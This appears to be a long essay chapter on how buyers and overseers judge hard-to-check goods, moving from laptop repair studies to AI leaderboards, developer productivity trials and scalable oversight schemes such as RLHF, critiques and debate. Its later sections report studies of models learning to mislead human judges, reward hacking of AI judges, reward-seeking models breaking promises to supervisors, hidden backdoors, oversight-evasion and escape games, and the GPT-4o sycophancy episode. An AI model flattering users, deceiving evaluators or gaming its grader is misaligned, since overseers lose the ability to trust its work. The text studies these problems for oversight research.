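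In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) tested whether customers get a better deal on a repair by learning something about the problem first. They used identical refurbished laptops in five German cities. They had loosened the memory modules, so each laptop beeped and would not start. A technician who opened the case would see the problem immediately and could fix it by pushing the modules back in. Websites explaining the beeps gave two possible causes, one of them the memory.

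Some customers told the shop only about the symptoms, while others added a vague guess from the internet. A correct guess did not reduce the price by much, and a wrong one raised it substantially. Since customers can't tell whether their guess is right, mentioning it costs them money on average. Other customers stated a price limit instead. A low limit hardly helped, and a high one more than doubled the average bill, though the bill stayed far below the limit. Second opinions may not help either. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite another German experiment in which telling a shop about a visit to a competitor neither lowered the price nor made a successful repair more likely.

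Online ratings worked better, even though the customers who write them can't tell whether they overpaid. In a second set of visits, shops with better ratings charged less for the same repair. The reviews were mostly about friendliness and whether the computer worked afterwards, and price played only a minor part. Apparently, shops that are friendly and fix the computer also tend to cheat customers less in ways they can't detect.

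This held only for reviews that the rating site Yelp considers reliable. Among reviews it does not recommend, more positive ratings went with higher prices, as one would expect if some dishonest shops write their own reviews. The results also help explain why reputation had so little effect in the laboratory, where buyers knew only their own history with each seller, whereas a rating combines the experience of many customers. However, Kerschbamer and colleagues mention another laboratory experiment in which public information about sellers' past behavior did not necessarily reduce fraud.

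### Who can establish the fault

The three purchases suggest when a refund is enough to keep a seller honest. Suppose a seller saves *g* by providing something worse than promised, the fault comes to light with probability *q*, and the seller then has to pay *F*. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when

qF ≥ g

If a garage saves $200 by doing a poor job on a $400 repair and risks only having to refund the price, customers have to discover the fault at least half the time for the poor job to be unprofitable. That rate is realistic for an uncomfortable mattress, provided that the buyer blames the mattress and can still return it. If customers discover only one fault in ten, the penalty has to be at least $2,000, which no refund policy provides but a court or regulator could impose.

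The condition doesn't require the buyer to find the fault. Liability can therefore protect buyers who can never evaluate what they bought, as long as somebody else can do so later and the evidence still exists. An unnecessary repair is hard to detect later because the car works, and the old part may be the only proof that the mechanic replaced something sound. Dulleck and colleagues conclude from their experiment that asking for old parts is no real remedy. But a driver can take the old part to another mechanic, while buyers in the experiment had nobody to show it to and no way to get their money back.

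Some purchases also take much more work to check than others. A laboratory can test a few tubs of protein powder for lead, and the results are useful to everyone who buys from those batches. To find out how often a garage does unnecessary work, somebody has to examine its repairs one car at a time, or send in cars with known faults, as the researchers did with their laptops.

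## AI assistants judged by their users

People who ask an AI assistant for help can tell whether the answer is clear and polite, and if they asked for a program, they can run it. But many people ask because they don't know the answer, so they may not be able to tell whether the reply is right. They will notice a bad film recommendation within an hour of starting the film, but they may never learn that an explanation of a tax rule was wrong.

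AI users' judgments shape the product more directly than shoppers' do. A phone company learns from its sales what customers liked, and then has to design another phone. An AI company can train its model on customers' ratings, so mistakes that customers tend to make in their ratings can shape the next version.

### How votes become rankings

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, runs the best-known public comparison of AI models. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes, a user writes a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the more helpful answer. Hiding the names removes the influence of brands, as in Brownlee's camera tests. Users also know what they wanted, because they wrote the requests.

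The site turns these votes into scores with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a strength *β*, and assumes that A's answer beats B's with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

This is the same curve as the Elo formula for the camera tests, on a different scale. The Bradley–Terry method uses all the votes at once to find the strengths that make them most likely. It can therefore rank models that users have never compared directly. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, the method predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time.

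Researchers can add a feature of the answers to the same formula:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γx)))

Here *x* is the difference between the two answers in a feature such as length, and *γ* measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning votes. If *γ* is zero, length is unrelated to winning once the models' strengths are taken into account.

### Long answers and irrelevant citations

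In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this method to study assistants that search the web. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, from users in 136 countries.

Voters tended to prefer longer answers. The coefficient for length was 0.334, so an answer one unit longer on the researchers' scale would win 58% of otherwise even contests. This preference may be reasonable, since people who ask for an analysis often want detail. It was less than half as strong for simple factual questions, where extra words are less useful.

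Voters favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage as supporting ones. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used an AI model to compare each claim with the page cited for it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, which correspond to winning 57.1% and 56.8% of votes in an otherwise even contest.

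These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. But a simple explanation for the pattern is that readers can check a claim against a citation only by opening and reading the page, and few do that before voting. Akesson's shoppers were similarly misled by headphone reviews that described a face cream.

The votes were not random, though. Miroyan and colleagues found that three experts who judged 100 of the conversations agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. That is close to the agreement between students and trained tasters about jam, and higher than the 57% agreement between Amazon's star ratings and Consumer Reports. It doesn't mean that 68% of the votes were correct, because the experts had to guess what the users wanted and could have shared the users' taste for confident but wrong answers.

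Formatting can also win votes. In 2024 the leaderboard's operators began publishing scores that adjust for length and for headings, lists and bold text, and several models changed rank. But some answers are longer because they are more thorough, and adjusting for length removes some of the credit they deserve.

### Publishing the best of ten

Developers could also raise their scores by choosing which ones to publish. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), LMArena let a small group of companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period the paper covers. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that corresponds to winning 64% of votes.

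Part of such a gain can be luck, because identical models get slightly different scores by chance and the developer picks the highest. The researchers submitted several versions of their own to the real site, and the highest score rose even when the versions were identical or nearly so.

LMArena disputed the paper's analysis and denied treating anyone unfairly, saying that any developer could submit more models. Equal access would make the contest fairer between companies, but readers would still see inflated scores. New votes after a model's release should gradually remove a gain that came from luck, but not one that came from choosing the version that best suits voters' tastes, because later voters probably share those tastes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site. The score then rises without the model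 becoming more useful elsewhere, much as phones once ran faster only in benchmark apps.

### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that users had liked in early tests. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

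OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

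OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company chose to trust the favourable numbers over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

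The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for messages celebrating their hunger, and it wrote them. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

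An earlier and shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. This seems a large part of the explanation. A thumbs-up records how somebody felt about one answer just after reading it, and praise can seem deserved the first time. People can recognise it as flattery when the same assistant praises everything, or when they compare their conversations and find that everybody's idea is brilliant. The early ratings and the later complaints could therefore both have been sincere. Unlike a thumbs-up, complaints also include reasons, as written reviews do.

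The episode is evidence both for and against users as judges. They approved of a harmful change, and their approval helped to cause it, but they also exposed it within about three days of release. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even if only a small fraction noticed, that was a lot of people. Large numbers also helped with the Galaxy Note 7, whose owners found the fires faster than a laboratory could have. It would be harder for users to expose a fault that each of them mistakes for good service.

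OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns like those its testers raised block a launch, even when the metrics are good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with faults that eventually annoy users, but not with wrong answers that they never discover.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Users can enjoy an assistant without knowing how much it helps them. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested how well experienced programmers judge that help. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers to do their normal work on large, established open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

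The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. Before starting, they predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available. They reported their own working times and usually recorded their screens. METR paid them $150 an hour.

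The table compares what people expected with what happened.

| Estimate | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a typical task that took 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but it had increased the time to 119. Months of experience with the tools had barely changed their opinion.

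Their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea which tasks would be long. But they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way, just as the owner of a single-hose air conditioner never feels how cool the same room would be with a second hose.

The screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the model and reviewing its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

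The slowdown is uncertain, because METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% and 16 people are a small sample. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to other kinds of work. These developers knew their projects extremely well, and each project contained more than a million lines of code on average, so the AI could help them less than it would help somebody starting a small program or exploring unfamiliar code. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before.

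### Better tools and unreliable estimates

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many programmers were using AI agents that could carry out a whole task on their own. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new data are unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

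Some developers refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably deterred more people. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks for which people expected AI to help most.

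Even so, METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers returning from the first study and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true improvement was probably larger, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence of its value. But developers had been just as convinced of the value of earlier tools that slowed them down, and their confidence now made it harder to check whether they were right.

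Self-reports have since become more enthusiastic. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project.

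METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers that put the increase at tenfold or more. METR could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

The tools have improved greatly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem of people withholding tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, with help from an AI model that METR assigned at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that progress is making these capabilities harder to measure.

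The 19% slowdown in early 2025 therefore doesn't show what programmers can do with AI now. But the study still shows that experienced programmers misjudged a tool's effect by 39 percentage points in work they knew well. Better models might reduce that error, because a large time saving is easier to notice than a small one. Even with a better model, though, users don't see the same task done without it.

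### What firms can measure

Users do notice many failures. The developers in METR's first trial rejected most of what the AI suggested, and anyone can see that a program has crashed. Programmers can also write automatic tests that the code either passes or fails, which turns part of the evaluation into verification. A firm can compare records from many employees instead of relying on how productive each of them feels.

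*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools increased coding productivity, but the firms' software output grew less. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which one programmer checks another's changes. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and more of the changes needed revision. The reviewers were evidently catching problems, but this took up some of the time the agents had saved.

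Epoch AI, a research organisation, studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change without AI. By this measure, engineers produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of their working days. The method avoids relying on engineers' assessments of themselves, but the AI models' estimates may be wrong, and a change can take a long time to reproduce without being useful.

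A US export control directive in June 2026 cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who switched with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 throughout, measuring how many of their proposed code changes were merged, or accepted into the project, within seven days.

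Access to Fable 5 raised this share by only 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Five other model upgrades in 2026 did not raise it.

The title of Hua's paper overstates these results, because the developers were mostly judging their own work. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% of those that were accepted or under study had been merged by their own authors, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. More than nine in ten changes were already being merged before Fable 5 came out, so a better model could not have raised the share much. Hua did find that automated checks failed about as often after the upgrades as before, and that result doesn't depend on the developers' opinions. But a better model can also produce code that is clearer or easier to maintain, which neither the merge rate nor the automated checks would show.

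### Benchmarks as a buyer's guide

Few people choosing an assistant can run an experiment, so many look at benchmark scores, which AI companies publish with most new models. The usual score is the share of questions or tasks a model gets right. That figure may not show how often a model fails at something it can normally do.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times. The researchers calculated the usual share of correct answers and also the chance that a model answers all four variants in a group correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

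| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The stricter score has to be lower because each additional answer is another chance to make a mistake. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the time. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. The usual score does not show whether a model fails occasionally at everything or always at a few things, and a buyer who wants to automate one particular job needs to know which.

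Trying the assistant first only partly solves the problem. If it gets 98% of one kind of task right, a user who tries 20 of them has about a two in three chance of seeing no mistakes. Many mistakes are also hard to spot. Kelly and colleagues found that in about 40% of the failures they examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Models often gave no sign of doubt, either. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%, although the researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right.

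The test understates how reliable models are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individuals working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below all four single-try scores in the table. But people and models find different things hard. Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, so someone who works only with text would learn little from the overall score.

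The advertised score may also come from a setting that the buyer doesn't use. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and higher effort takes longer and costs more. Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 correct answers fell from 80.5% at high effort to 63.1% at low effort.

One alternative is to test models on the work the buyer needs. Epoch AI did this with tasks from its staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard expected of an employee.

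The Remote Labor Index does something similar with freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's as at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 8.3%, compared with 2.5% for the best model when the index began. Hua could hardly tell users of these same two models apart by their merged code. Most of the index's projects are not programming, which may explain some of the difference. But its evaluators could also compare the AI's work with a professional's, which a client who hires only an AI cannot do.

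## Oversight designs that rely on easy evaluation

The Remote Labor Index compares AI systems' work with professionals' work. Researchers planning for more capable systems expect this comparison to become impossible for some work, because no professional will be able to do it. They have proposed several ways for people to keep judging such work, and all of them depend to some degree on evaluation being easier than generation.

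### Who judges, and with what help

RLHF is the simplest design. Having a person judge every answer would cost too much, so a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer and scores the rest. The reward model also reproduces people's mistakes.

Judges can get help from AI-written critiques, which list possible flaws in an answer for them to confirm.

Recursive reward modelling repeats this step. People train AI assistants on tasks they can evaluate unaided, use those assistants to evaluate harder work, and train a new system on the resulting verdicts. That system then helps them evaluate work that is harder still. Leike wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that this depends on people with assistants having an advantage over an AI generator of similar ability. He expected it to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research,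 but not indefinitely. Wentworth distrusts a related scheme of Christiano's, in which a person splits a question among AI systems that split it further. He argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that delegation already goes badly, and that repeating it at every level makes it worse.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally able opponent is looking for the flaw.

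The most ambitious design is Leike's plan to hand alignment research itself to AI systems.

| Design | Judge | Help for the judge | How a missed flaw might come to light | Training on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People | Usually none | Users complain after release | Yes |
| AI critiques | People or a weaker AI | A list of possible flaws | A better critic finds it | Optional |
| Recursive reward modelling | People | Assistants trained on easier tasks | People check each assistant's work separately | Yes |
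| Debate | People or a weaker AI | Opposing arguments | The opponent should expose it before the verdict | Optional |
| Delegated research | Researchers, benchmarks or other AI systems | Experiments and replication | A later experiment fails, or the next AI system misbehaves | Optional |

### Three minutes to spot a wrong answer

A model trained on people's verdicts can learn to produce the errors that people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They showed 35 people a model's choice between two answers to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, then gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Another ten people, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The judges saw work from models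 before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' errors before RLHF | Judges' errors after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts of judges without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

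The models' answers were barely more accurate after training. In the first row, judges did worse than chance. They accepted wrong answers 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0% before training.

The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed all the judges' tests. Nobody had trained the models to deceive. The reward that Wen and colleagues chose for programs had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between judges. A proxy can therefore match people's judgment closely and still lead a model to produce flaws that people overlook.

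These were small models by current standards, and judges with more time or better tools would probably have caught more errors. However, one tool that reads a model's internal activity did no better than chance on these answers, even though it had detected deliberately sabotaged models almost perfectly.

### What a critic adds

Leike was encouraged by an experiment in which AI critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. The model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people, so he suspected they had missed flaws because they had not been very careful. He also worried that a model might not mention flaws it could detect. Researchers had tested for this by comparing the flaws a model could recognise with those it mentioned in its critiques. The gap was surprisingly small, but it did not shrink in larger models.

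A critic is most useful when it judges better than the person or model it advises. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker AI models judged stronger ones' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. In one condition, the stronger model defended its answer unopposed, and in the other, a critic could agree or disagree with it.

The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. One of these pairs was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5%. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers.

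In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers much less often after receiving a critique, and tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but Elasky and colleagues suggest checking, before relying on a critic, whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can, and whether the judge verifies its claims. They also found that a single critique provided most of the benefit, and that further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

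### Debate before human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The five experiments with people had 507 participants in total.

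In the main experiment, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The improvement from debate is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had merely confused everybody into guessing. But it rose above 50%, and the best method of combining several people's votes reached 65.3%.

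Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may have been due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

### Training a model to argue

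Carro's debaters did not learn from the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team that included Rohin Shah used a judge's verdicts to train a model. The model solved mathematics problems and acted as a critic of its own solutions, while a weaker AI model judged whether each solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was one minus that share.

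Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Keeping accuracy from falling after its peak may matter more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

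Debate also gave the critic a chance to exploit the judge. In early experiments, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. They think training with debate would probably produce such manipulation by default. They could recognise it because mathematics problems have known answers, but designers working on open-ended research would have much less evidence for detecting it.

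### When the judge falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker overseer succeeds. They had AI models play four games, with one side trying to evade the other's oversight. They measured general ability with Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, where a 400-point lead corresponds to winning 91% of votes. If the system under supervision led by 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed at these rates:

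| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

These estimates assume a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every one of them has to succeed. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that the rules give the overseer a head start of *a* points. If *n* equal steps cover a total gap of *D* points, the chance that they all succeed is

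P = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]ⁿ

With a gap of 400 points and a 400-point head start for the overseer, oversight succeeds 50% of the time in one step, 58% in two and 56% in three. With no head start, it succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two. Dividing the gap into smaller steps therefore helps only when the task already favours the overseer.

Debate did best partly because stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while stronger judges were more accurate. But this result assumes that the debaters oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might collude. In the backdoor game, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot, which is mildly reassuring.

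### A model that follows its grader

An AI system can do what its developers want because they want it, or because its grader rewards it. These motives are hard to tell apart until what the developers want differs from what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them by training copies of the same model on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

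The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model OpenAI released. But they suggest that training on verdicts can make a model's behavior depend more on what will earn a good verdict.

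Such a model may behave well whenever it expects a grader to check, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly in the laboratory. Punishing the bad behaviour that evaluators find may not help either because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, the model might only learn what the grader rewards in those situations.

### The limits Leike set

Leike anticipated several of these problems in a 2022 essay. He warned about work designed to fool its judge and gave examples. Go programs that play far better than any person still lose to simple tricks. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible could read the training code carefully and approve it.

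Leike also asked how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. Programmers usually find out whether code works by running it, but that would be dangerous if the code might contain an attack. He thought it could then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw, which would make evaluation harder than generation. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". If they are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research, AI may speed up capabilities research more.

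A further problem is that optimising too hard for any measure of research quality will eventually produce research that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed. Leike accepted this but thought such measures could still be useful for a while.

An AI system may be right without being able to show why. Leike discusses a hypothetical system that designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body but cannot explain its predictions. People could test the drug in trials, but those would miss side effects that take many years to appear. His plan requires discarding whatever people cannot evaluate. This protects them from some bad work but gives up much of what a more capable system could offer.

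### Where checking is cheap

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, describes the tasks where these problems are smallest. According to his law, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In the best tasks for training, everyone agrees on what makes a solution good, and a computer can check many solutions at once, within seconds. The results of the check should closely match real quality and show which of two solutions is better, not just whether each passes.

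Mathematical proof comes close to this ideal, except for the last condition. AI systems now write proofs in the formal language of Lean, a proof checker that tests every step, so a reader does not have to trust the author or follow the argument. Leike suggested in 2022 that a theorem-proving AI could be useful for alignment research and fairly safe for this reason. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and Wentworth's search for a provably best refrigerator failed at this step.

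Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, such as by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests for a program. Wen's experiment shows how much this depends on the tests being thorough. In an example much like Leike's smartphones, Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, although a team of engineers took years to build it. A layperson can see whether photographs load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. Wei accepts that some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can quickly invent a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy.

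The law fits what researchers have seen since, although Wei offers no measurements to support it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Redwood Research similarly complains that AI systems hardly seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check.

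### Alignment research as work to be judged

Leike, by then at Anthropic, restated his case in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He is more optimistic than ever about aligning AI, but admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success. He counts automated alignment research among them.

Leike does not think this has to stop the plan, because researchers could still read and understand the work of an AI system only about as good as they are in their own field. They could have AI systems try many ideas, pick out the most interesting results and replicate them repeatedly. Some parts of the research also have numerical measures of progress. In April 2026 he added on X that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste.

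An Anthropic experiment from that month, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, shows both the promise and the limits of such measures. Claude looked for better ways for a weak AI model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 meant that it reached its full ability. According to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, a summary of the study, human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. The score accurately measured success on small models, but the winning method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models.

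Anthropic chose another set of problems for its automated researchers partly because public benchmarks could measure success, for example at reducing deception or resisting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Joe Carlsmith had argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people should be most optimistic about research they can check through experiments or formal methods. He recommended having AI systems do a great deal of that research first, because the results could help people evaluate conceptual work, which can't be checked in either of those ways.

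AI systems that do research could mislead the people who rely on them even if the systems are honest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that work on fuzzy tasks would contain systematic errors that nobody notices. People could also combine sound findings into an overconfident conclusion that a new system is safe. A commenter on Leike's post wrote that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake. The replications Leike proposes would catch chance errors but not errors that all the copies share.

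Christiano's recent view is also more cautious than his 2022 comments might suggest. In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), he said that better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he did not think any current approach had a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hoped AI systems would find a solution themselves.

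### One property that nobody can check

Wentworth illustrates his objection that a single uncheckable property can block delegation with a company where 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that can be launched only once. The product works only if every part does. If each part has a 99% chance of being right, the launch has only a 37% chance of succeeding. Even after a failure, a worker cannot tell whether their own part was at fault, because finding out would be a large project in itself.

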